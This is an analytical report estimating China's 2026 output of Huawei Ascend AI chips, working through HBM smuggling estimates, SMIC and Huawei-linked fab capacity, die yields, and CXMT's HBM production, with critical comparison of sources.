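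Revenue can also rise for innocent reasons. AI Frontiers reports that the price of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary computers, rose by about 50% in the last quarter of 2025. A distributor that sold the same quantity of ordinary memory at the new prices would appear to be smuggling. And if CoAsia sells memory to Faraday, which resells it, adding up both companies' extra revenue counts the same memory twice.

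Other errors would make the estimate too low. For example, the smuggler in The Information's report works through his own design firm, so his sales wouldn't appear in the filings of CoAsia or Faraday. Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and says that readers should treat it as a scenario. The total of 80,000 chips is what one reading of the revenue figures would imply, so it would be misleading to cite it as a count of smuggled memory.

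Epoch AI uses the $15 price again in a scenario for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100) to roughly 11 million, still only about 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Epoch AI calls $15 a "very conservative" price, which is true here because the memory would cost over $80 billion at $30. In the revenue calculation, by contrast, a low price makes the smuggling look larger.

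### Logic dies from TSMC

SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei also still gets logic dies from TSMC, but for parts other than the accelerator. In their September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues said they thought TSMC was making the switch chips for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and that Huawei was getting these chips through shell companies and stockpiling them. They also thought TSMC was making Huawei's server processor, the Kunpeng 930, on its 5 nm process.

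The claim that Huawei still uses shell companies is weaker than the allegation about CoAsia. Patel and colleagues refer to "ample evidence" for it, but they name no intermediary and give no measurements of the dies. In April 2025 they had also passed on a rumour, which they said they couldn't verify, that another company was supplying Huawei with TSMC wafers. Fortune reported TSMC's promise to investigate any sign of a problem in October 2024, before either claim was made, so the promise isn't a response to them.

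A laboratory could check fairly easily whether TSMC made the Kunpeng 930's die. TSMC's 5 nm process is denser than anything SMIC had in mass production in 2025, so their dies would be easier to tell apart than with the 910B. To prove recent diversion, the laboratory would also need evidence of when TSMC made the die, because TSMC was already making 5 nm chips for Huawei before the 2020 cutoff.

The January 2025 foundry rule might not stop such orders, because it is mainly meant to catch powerful AI processors. If an intermediary ordered a switch chip in its own name, the factory might correctly conclude that the chip was not an AI processor without discovering that it was for Huawei.

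If SemiAnalysis is right, an Ascend chip with an SMIC logic die would still pass the wafer test, even in a server with a processor from TSMC, but a claim that the whole server is domestic would fail. SMIC could also use the capacity it saved to make more Ascend dies.

Huawei gets a similar benefit from other Chinese companies' legal orders at TSMC. These companies can still use TSMC for chips that the performance rules don't restrict, and Oppo and Xiaomi have their phone processors made there. Patel and colleagues argue that this relieves SMIC from having to supply phone chips for the whole country. A phone processor that Xiaomi designs and TSMC legally makes passes the designer test but fails the wafer test. TSMC's reported tightening in November 2026 may reduce this access.

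### Enforcement and rule changes in 2026

No customs authority appears to have announced a seizure of loose HBM by early December 2026. Two seizures that year involved other chips.

In October, Malaysian customs seized advanced AI chips worth about 49.5 million ringgit at the country's main airport while pursuing a suspected smuggling syndicate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Malaysia had introduced its own controls on the movement of American AI chips the year before. The case shows that people smuggle finished AI chips, which makes a trade in memory more believable, but it doesn't show what goes into Ascend chips.

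The other case was at Hong Kong's border with Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reported in July that officers had found about 225,000 chips worth about $790,000 and two men had been charged. The authorities didn't specify the type of chip, but they were worth about $3.50 each on average, far too little for HBM. At the Shenzhen broker's price, $790,000 would buy fewer than 200 stacks of HBM, enough for 49 Ascend 950DTs.

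The lack of seizures is weak evidence that little HBM is getting through, because customs officers find only part of what smugglers carry. In February AI Frontiers argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security had too few resources to counter the incentive to smuggle. It urged the bureau to warn chipmakers and packaging companies about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove, and to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean firms had knowingly broken the rules. It also called on Congress to reward whistleblowers and raise the bureau's budget by 60%, to $303 million.

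The rule change most likely to affect demand for smuggled memory came in January and opened the way for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. AI Frontiers points out that the H200 has considerably more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips, so a company that can buy one gets the benefit of foreign HBM without importing any separately. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation in the same week added to the cost of these sales by putting a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. If the Shenzhen broker's price is accurate, H200 sales had not met the demand for loose memory by November.

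## Estimating how many processor dies China makes

Once the TSMC dies run out, Huawei can make only as many Ascend chips as Chinese factories can supply with logic dies. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes a count, so analysts start from the factories' capacity:

chips per month = wafers per month × share given to the chip × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

A wafer is a silicon disc, 300 mm across, on which the factory prints many copies of a die before cutting them apart. Anyone who knows the size of a die can calculate how many fit on a wafer and estimate how many will work. The number of wafers and the share used for accelerators are harder to establish, because the figures come from unnamed sources and analysts' models.

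### How many of the dies work

Every wafer has some defects. If they fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is

Y = exp(−D × A)

Epoch AI's example uses the Kirin 9020 phone chip, which has a 137 mm² die, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. D is then −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37 cm², or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this D to larger dies. A standard approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a wafer as π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A), where the second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge.

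| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% (assumed) | 321 |
| Ascend 950, each of two | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C, each of two | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Close to the largest printable | 800 mm² | 64 | 12% | 8 |

The results depend heavily on the assumption that 70% of the phone chips work. If only 60% worked, the yield of a 400 mm² die would be 23%, and if 80% worked, it would be 52%. One reported figure is at least compatible with 70%. According to Tom's Hardware, about four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon miss their targets, and the formula gives a 20% yield for a die of about 620 mm².

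The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may ruin the same die and leave its neighbours intact. Starting from the same 70%, a common formula that allows for moderate clustering gives yields of 41%, 26% and 22% for the three larger dies.

Huawei can also sell dies that are partly defective. An accelerator contains many copies of the same core, so the manufacturer can switch off the bad ones and sell the die as a slower version. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Ascend 950 dies meet the target specification, and that the rest have defects, run too slowly or use too much power. Huawei sorts the dies into several versions. The full design has 36 cores for matrix arithmetic, and the 950PR that Shan and Patel tested had 28.

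This can make a big difference to the yield. Suppose that cores Huawei can switch off take up half the area of a 400 mm² die. A defect in that half makes the chip somewhat slower, and only a defect in the other half ruins the die. The usable yield is then exp(−0.26 × 2), or 59%, compared with 35% for perfect dies. The one-half share is invented, but the example shows why a yield figure means little unless one knows which versions count as working.

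### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

The yields in the table support Epoch AI's explanation that Huawei made the 950's dies smaller to reduce SMIC's losses. Many of the 910C's larger dies came from TSMC, whose process was mature. At a third of the table's defect density, 56% of those larger dies would work.

Based on the table's figures, one wafer provides enough working dies for 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950. Part of the increase comes from using less silicon per chip. But the area of working silicon per wafer also roughly doubles, from about 9,300 mm² to 20,000 mm², so Huawei gets more computing power from each wafer.

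The comparison assumes equal defect densities. The Kirin 9020 in the example is made on SMIC's N+2 process. If SMIC makes the 950 on the newer N+3 process, the gain may be smaller, because a new process usually starts with more defects.

### How many advanced wafers China can process

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times had reported a month earlier that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, which would mean 90,000 wafers a month if it started from 45,000.

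KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a later Nikkei story from February 2026, has a much lower starting point. It cites two people who said China was producing fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. According to the story, output may not rise that much, because export controls limit access to the best foreign machines.

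No published source reconciles the 20,000 with the 45,000. The lower figure describes output and the higher one capacity, which could account for part of the gap. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to pass a wafer through its equipment more times to print the finest layers, and the same machines process fewer wafers of the densest chips. But the gap is large, and at least one of the figures may be wrong.

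The investment bank UBS offers a third estimate, but it is unclear whether its figures are for total capacity or capacity added each year. Tom's Hardware reads them as a total, meaning that China could process 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, counting all processes at 28 nm and below. It concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must handle considerably fewer, which would support the lower estimate. However, the UBS sentence it quotes refers to the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced factories, rising to 50,000 or 60,000 in 2026. If UBS meant the amount added each year, its figures support the higher estimate.

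SMIC's published results aren't enough to estimate how many processor dies China makes, because they cover the whole company and most of its wafers use older processes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. In November, SMIC attributed part of another record quarter to AI-related chips, but the examples in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) are power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which is an accelerator.

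SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 is a better guide to how many chips Huawei finishes in 2026 than SMIC's capacity in 2026. JP Morgan estimates that a packaged Ascend takes about eight months to make from the time SMIC starts the wafer, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. On that estimate, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. Any lines that opened in the summer of 2026 will mostly affect output in 2027.

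### Factories linked to Huawei

SMIC may not remain the only large supplier. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year, and two more in 2026. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, the newspaper estimated that the three factories together could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. That would at least double China's capacity for advanced dies from its 2025 level.

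The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, put the state funding for Huawei's move into chip production at about $30 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by eeNews Europe. One of the factories named in the report belongs to Pengxinwei (PXW), a Shenzhen company run by a former Huawei executive. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates some of these plants. They estimate that it spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer.

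Huawei has rejected reports that it runs a network of state-backed chip factories, according to *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*. TechRadar also notes a denial when reporting a claim that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 of them. The spending and satellite pictures make it hard to believe that Huawei has no part in these factories. But the denial could be true in a narrow sense, because a company can finance a plant, send engineers and buy all its output without owning it.

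An estimate of logic dies depends more on what the factories make, and many of them seem to make other things. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes Financial Times satellite images of three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, under construction since 2022. The newspaper linked one to Huawei and the others to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory. The trade publication DIGITIMES cites sources who thought the supposed Huawei plant was probably SwaySure's too.

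DIGITIMES also counted nine production factories at three other Huawei-linked companies in May 2025. Five belonged to SiEn, which specialises in chips for connected devices; two to PST, which focuses on phone chips; and two to PXW. According to Tom's Hardware, PXW and another Huawei-linked company, Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot and development lines, some for processes more advanced than 10 nm. A count of nine or eleven factories therefore greatly overstates the number that could make an Ascend die.

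According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume Chinese chips in September 2025. No published teardown has since attributed an Ascend die to another Chinese factory. An estimate for 2026 can reasonably exclude the Huawei-linked plants, though they may add a large number of dies from 2027.

### How many wafers the 2026 chips would need

Starting from the number of chips and working backwards shows how much of the capacity Huawei would have to use. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026: 750,000 of the PR version and 320,000 of the DT. With two dies per chip, an 80% packaging yield and 50 working dies per wafer, they need:

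1,070,000 × 2 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 50 = 53,500 wafers, or about 4,500 a month

Epoch AI also expects 430,000 units of the 910C, which would need 1,075,000 dies, allowing for packaging losses. If Huawei had 440,000 TSMC dies left, as calculated from its shipments, SMIC would have to supply the other 635,000. At 14 dies per wafer, that takes about 3,800 wafers a month. Both chips together would take about 8,300 wafers a month, which is 18% of a capacity of 45,000 and 42% of a capacity of 20,000.

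Huawei's phone chips use the same production lines. Making 30 million of them a year, an illustrative number, would take another 7,800 wafers a month at the yield in the table. That would leave SMIC with almost 29,000 wafers a month for everyone else on the higher capacity estimate, and fewer than 4,000 on the lower one.

Other companies appear to be short of capacity. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 process could sharply limit Cambricon's plan to more than triple its output in 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) called that capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability. A shortage is easier to explain with 20,000 wafers than with 45,000, though it could also exist at 45,000 if yields were much worse than in the table.

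Reports of Huawei's plans also disagree. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources expected as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including enough for 600,000 910C chips, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. At two dies per chip, that would require 3 million dies. Huawei may have raised its plans once it could get more dies from each wafer, but the earlier report is a reason to treat 1.5 million chips as a high estimate until someone counts actual shipments.

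### Which SMIC process the Ascend 950 uses

Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware write that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, but neither cites a teardown. The published N+3 measurements, including those by Ahmad and Wagner, come from the Kirin 9030, whose die is only about 140 mm².

Shan and Patel had a working 950PR in October and ran tests on it. They timed how long each core took to fetch data and found two groups of cores that match the two logic dies. Software tests like these can reveal how a chip is organised, but they can't measure its transistors or identify the factory that made it.

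The size of the 950 die is weak evidence that it is made on N+3. Each die has 18 cores on about 400 mm², or about 22 mm² per core, while the 910B die has about 25 cores on 666 mm², or 27 mm² per core. This 17% reduction is close to the 18% reduction in area from N+2 to N+3, but Huawei redesigned the cores between the two chips, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

SMIC most likely made the 950PR's die on N+3, with N+2 as the main alternative, but the dates leave some doubt. Huawei sent out samples in January 2026. If they took the usual eight months, SMIC started the wafers around May 2025, very early in the life of N+3. A factory can rush samples through faster than normal production, so this timing doesn't rule out N+3. Measuring the die's lower wiring would settle the question.

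### The dispute over whether logic dies are scarce

In 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's output at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips a year. Patel and colleagues rejected the figure as "significantly off the mark" and argued that SMIC would no longer be limiting Ascend production by the end of that year. In March 2026, the month Huawei launched the 950PR, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because such large dies would have low yields on a new process without EUV.

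A count of 200,000 is almost certainly too low for all Ascend chips. Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That would average $37,500 per chip for 200,000 chips, which is nearly the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300. If the total is instead the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate, the average is about $9,300. Some of the revenue may come from whole systems, but hardly enough to make 200,000 plausible.

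The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is more defensible as an estimate of chips with SMIC dies. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could have covered nearly all its production in 2024 and 2025, so its shipments don't show that SMIC supplied the dies for more than 200,000 chips in either year. The 950 is a better test because Huawei designed it for SMIC to manufacture. Huawei's reported target of 750,000 950PRs for 2026 is nearly four times the department's figure, but most shipments were due in the second half of the year, and no public count shows whether Huawei met the target.

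TechInsights qualified its view in May in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), which said that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and a viable product. The 950 has that design. If SMIC makes it on N+3, Huawei's sales show that the March prediction was too sweeping, although the chip's several cut-down versions suggest that TechInsights was right to expect yield problems.

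An accelerator can also be profitable at a lower yield than a cheap chip can. Suppose an N+3 wafer costs $15,000 and only 7% of its 400 mm² dies work, or ten per wafer. Each working die then costs $1,500. A 950 uses two, which together cost $3,000, and Epoch AI expects the DT version to sell for around $20,000. Huawei could still make money at that yield, but the million or so 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 22,000 wafers a month, more than China's entire output under the lower capacity estimate.

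Patel and colleagues' figures are roughly consistent with the yields in the table. They say that with enough memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At 14 working dies per wafer, the 60,000 wafers a month they expect that year would yield about 10 million dies, enough for 5 million chips before packaging losses. That is an upper limit, because SMIC would have to make nothing else on those lines. They also say that 20,000 wafers a month can produce millions of Ascend dies "per month", which must be a mistake, since that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every one works.

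Patel and colleagues' main conclusion, that memory is scarcer than logic, was about chips with HBM. The 950PR probably uses slower memory. Tom's Hardware reported that 750,000 units would not meet demand and that the chip's price had risen by about 20%. If the 950PR doesn't use HBM, a lack of HBM can't explain that shortage. Likely causes include SMIC's supply of working dies, packaging, and the supply of the slower memory. The conclusion probably still holds for the 950DT, which needs HBM.

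## Estimating how much accelerator memory China makes

Huawei has probably used up most of its foreign HBM, so it depends on Chinese memory factories and smugglers for the memory in its Ascend 950DT. None of the factories publishes its HBM output, so analysts estimate it from wafer counts and yields, as they do for logic dies. Huawei also doesn't name the maker of the memory in its 950 chips, which makes the estimate harder.

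### Why HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory

A factory making HBM prints memory dies on a wafer, much as it would for laptop memory, but it also etches thousands of deep holes in each die and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias. It then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until about 50 micrometres of silicon remain, roughly a fifteenth of the original thickness. After cutting the wafer into dies, it stacks them on the base die and bonds each one to the one below.

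Dies this thin crack and warp easily, and the heat of bonding strains them. If the top die in a stack cracks, the factory can lose the whole stack instead of the one die it would lose with ordinary memory.

Because every layer has to work, the losses compound. If each of eight bonding steps succeeds 97% of the time, the share of good stacks is 0.97⁸, or 78%. With 12 layers, it is 69%.

Many dies fail before stacking starts. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, June 2026) assumes that 35% of the dies for CXMT's 8-high HBM3 pass their tests on the wafer and that 70% of those survive the later steps, for an overall yield of about 25%. HBM dies fail more often than ordinary ones because they are larger and have to meet stricter requirements. By these figures, most of the loss comes before stacking, although the article calls stacking CXMT's major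 obstacle.

They expect a lower yield from 12-high stacks. If the 70% yield for 8-high stacks depended only on eight equally risky bonding steps, each step would succeed about 95.6% of the time, and only 59% of 12-high stacks would survive. The overall yield would then be about 20%.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a comparable wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory very profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, when it sold almost no HBM. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to shift wafers to HBM anyway, under pressure from a government that wants Chinese AI chips.

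### CXMT's progress up to December 2026

The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei started CXMT in 2016, using technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. In October 2025 it was aiming to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, according to DIGITIMES.

In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical barriers and the requirement to use Chinese suppliers were delaying the planned mass production of HBM3. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported a delay to the second half of the year. In May, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean newspaper ET News, reported that 8-high HBM3 was still due to enter mass production in 2026, followed by 12-high stacks in 2027.

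At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E on a small scale. That would be earlier than planned. According to The Investor, a Korean business site that summarised the report, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. None of the three companies has confirmed this.

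On 28 October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said that limited production would begin within two months. The August report probably describes an earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called the August output "risk production", which means running wafers before the process is fully proven. Customers can test the samples while the factory prepares to make memory for sale.

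The Reuters article leaves both the yield and the speed of CXMT's memory in doubt. It defines yield as the share of "chips" that meet specifications, which could mean single dies or finished stacks. If it means dies, and 70% of them survive stacking, the overall yield is only 14% to 21%. One source also said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, so the HBM3E name overstates its speed.

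CXMT was going ahead despite the losses because its customers were short of memory. Reuters had reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs complicated their plans to expand production.

CXMT had probably not reached volume production of HBM3 by late November. In June, Wang and colleagues thought it was still struggling to produce a stable supply of 8-high HBM3 and might skip that generation. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. CXMT's production of the newer HBM3E in small quantities doesn't show that it makes HBM3 in large ones.

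Headlines about "mass production" are a poor guide to how much accelerator memory China makes. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* used the term for HBM2 when CXMT's foreign rivals were already mass-producing HBM3E, a later generation. In 2025, about 99% of CXMT's revenue still came from ordinary memory. Reported numbers of wafers or stacks are more useful for estimating output.

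### XMC, SwaySure and a smaller maker

XMC, the Wuhan manufacturer, may supply some HBM to Huawei. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2024 that the two were developing it together. Huawei called this a "rumour", and XMC said there was no such collaboration or timeline for one. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that XMC and the storage-chip maker YMTC could reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027. There is no public figure for XMC's output. JHICC, a memory maker in Fujian province, produces some HBM2E, but TrendForce describes this production as limited in scale and mainly for testing and niche uses.

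SwaySure is a Shenzhen company founded in March 2022. Like Huawei, it is on the US Entity List. In July 2026 several outlets reported that Huawei, SwaySure and Chinese government bodies were planning a memory factory together (for example, DIGITIMES's *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* describes the project as Huawei's attempt to get its own supply of HBM.

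This is less well supported than it looks from the number of articles. The technology site tbreak traced the details to a single account on X, and noted that another site, Wccftech, had rated the story "plausible" with 55% confidence. The account described a capacity of around 140,000 wafers a month, which would be about half of CXMT's, and 28 nm memory, which is several generations behind CXMT's current process.

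Huawei denies the claims and the wider reports of a factory network. The Financial Times's satellite pictures and the US listing make some connection between Huawei and SwaySure plausible, but neither shows that SwaySure makes HBM. A factory still at the planning stage in July 2026 can't have supplied memory for that year's Ascend chips, so an estimate for 2026 should include no memory from SwaySure.

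### What "self-developed" memory means

Huawei presents the memory in its 950PR (HiBL 1.0) and 950DT (HiZQ 2.0) as its own. But a company can develop memory without making it, by designing the base die, choosing how many wires connect the stack to the processor, and buying the memory dies from a manufacturer. Nvidia is developing custom base dies for its future HBM, according to Epoch AI, and still buys its HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei could likewise have designed HiZQ around dies from CXMT, XMC or a Korean company. The names therefore show only that the memory passes the designer test.

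### Is the 950PR's memory HBM?

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, partly because of a picture said to show the chip. In the picture, large memory modules sit above and below two logic dies, and they appear to be too far from the dies for HBM. Nobody has confirmed that the picture is genuine. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed something between the two kinds of memory for Huawei.

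However, when Shan and Patel ran Huawei's monitoring tool on a 950PR, it listed 131,072 MB (128 GB) under the heading "HBM-Usage" and zero in a separate column for other memory. They also call the memory HBM and write that Huawei sells versions of the 950 with stacks of different heights. According to the headline of Downing's article, too, Huawei ships HBM.

The software label is weak evidence. Huawei used HBM in its earlier accelerators, and its programmers may have kept the old heading so that customers' scripts would still work. The label shows how Huawei classifies the memory, but a memory engineer might classify it differently.

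The chip's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s doesn't show whether it uses HBM either. Eight HBM stacks of 16 GB would each run at only 200 GB/s, about half the speed of HBM2E. Four stacks of 32 GB would run at about HBM2E's speed, but each would hold twice as much as the stacks Huawei stockpiled. LPDDR5X running at 8.5 gigabits per second on each data wire would need about 1,500 wires, compared with 64 in a typical high-end phone. Each option would be unusual. But 1.6 TB/s is possible without HBM, since Epoch AI gives the same figure for an Nvidia workstation card that uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory.

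A better argument for Epoch AI's view comes from quantity. Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs requires

750,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.8 = 120 million GB

at the 80% packaging yield used for the other Ascend chips. Epoch AI's supply model, worked through below, implies that CXMT makes only about 34 million GB of HBM for the year's accelerators. If the 950PR used Chinese HBM, Chinese factories would have to be making several times more than that model allows.

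CXMT could easily supply the same 120 million GB if it were LPDDR. It fits about 1,240 of its 16-gigabit dies on a wafer, based on the die size in the phone teardown. If 80% of them work, each wafer provides about 2,000 GB, so Huawei would need 60,000 wafers in the year, or 5,000 a month, which is about 2% of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025.

So the 950PR's memory is probably not conventional HBM, though it could be an unusual stacked design that Huawei labels HBM. CXMT is the most likely maker because it had plenty of LPDDR by early 2026. But SemiAnalysis found Samsung LPDDR in some of Huawei's Mate 80 phones, so even cheap memory may be foreign.

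### Who could make the 950DT's memory

The 950DT clearly needs HBM. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's documentation lists four HBM stacks with a total bandwidth of 4 TB/s, so each stack must deliver 1 TB/s. A stack that follows the HBM3 standard delivers about 0.82 TB/s, while HBM3E can reach 1.23 TB/s.

This makes it harder to assume that CXMT's ordinary product is inside. If its HBM3E performs like HBM3, as one of Reuters's sources said, four stacks would provide only about 3.3 TB/s. But Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard, which would let them make up for slower memory.

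A wider connection is one way to do that. In February 2027, Huawei is due to present a custom HBM design at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, the design builds the memory controllers into the stack and joins five layers of silicon. According to the paper's title, it has 4,096 data connections, four times as many as HBM3E. Each connection would need to carry only 2 gigabits per second for the stack to reach 1 TB/s, compared with nearly 8 in a standard HBM3E stack. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design's data pins are twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce.

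Huawei's method bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up, so the manufacturer can't select only working dies to stack. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and none could be repaired, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the five-layer stacks would work. A conference paper doesn't show that anyone makes the design in volume, and neither article links the design to the 950DT.

Epoch AI points out that the 96 GB version of the 950DT has the same 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth as the 144 GB version. A 144 GB chip with one failed stack would have 108 GB and 3 TB/s, so the smaller version more likely has four stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. That would suit CXMT because 8-high stacks are easier to make, but Korean companies make them too.

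Shan and Patel report that many of Huawei's memory stacks miss their target, and that Huawei pairs the weaker ones with weaker logic dies. This suggests an inexperienced manufacturer, although Korean stacks that smugglers had removed from other packages might also vary. CXMT is a reasonable first guess for the maker of HiZQ 2.0, but that guess is much less certain than the one for HiBL. A teardown could identify the maker more reliably.

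### How far LPDDR can replace HBM

Huawei could avoid the HBM shortage by putting slower memory in more of its chips. Patel and colleagues dismissed this in 2025, arguing that LPDDR and graphics memory were unsuitable for the leading language models or for serving them at scale. The 950PR suggests they were too strict, since Huawei can use it for prefill and leave decode to the 950DT.

This substitution has limits, because a data centre with many 950PRs and few 950DTs could process prompts quickly but generate text slowly. According to Epoch AI, the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap to 2029 show no plan to use slower memory in later chips. Epoch AI adds that a severe enough shortage could change this, and that new ways of running models might need less bandwidth.

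### Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 units of the 96 GB 950DT. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 a month in late 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It treats each figure as the rate at the end of the year and applies its five-month lag between memory wafer and finished accelerator.

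The chips finished in 2026 therefore depend on wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT's rate was far below 30,000 wafers a month. The next table adds up the wafers for each year, assuming the rate was zero at the end of 2024 and rises in a straight line between the year-end figures.

| Year the chips are finished | HBM wafers a month at year-end | Total wafers behind that year's chips | Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM |
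|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 106,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 726,000 | 65% |

Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give 360,000 wafers for 2026, more than three times too many.

Huawei's share falls in the model because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others will want more of the memory. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. This is the least supported part of the model because little has been published about XMC's HBM, but XMC's memory accounts for only about 28,000 of the 240,000 chips.

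Working backwards shows how much memory the estimate requires. At an 80% packaging yield, 240,000 chips with four stacks each use 1.2 million stacks, or 28.8 million GB. Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's output plus XMC's tenth, which together equal 85% of what CXMT makes. CXMT's own output must therefore be

28.8 million GB ÷ 0.85 = 33.9 million GB

or about 1.4 million stacks. Spread over 106,000 wafers, that is 320 GB per wafer.

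A figure of 320 GB per wafer is believable. CXMT's ordinary memory stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. If its HBM loses as much density as SK Hynix's does, a 24-gigabit die covers about 148 mm² and roughly 420 fit on a wafer. They would hold about 1,270 GB if every die went into a working stack, so 320 GB implies an overall yield of 25%. That matches Wang and colleagues' assumption and is in the middle of the range that Reuters later reported for HBM3E. The same wafers would supply enough memory for 190,000 chips at a 20% yield, 285,000 at 30%, and about 670,000 at SK Hynix's 70%.

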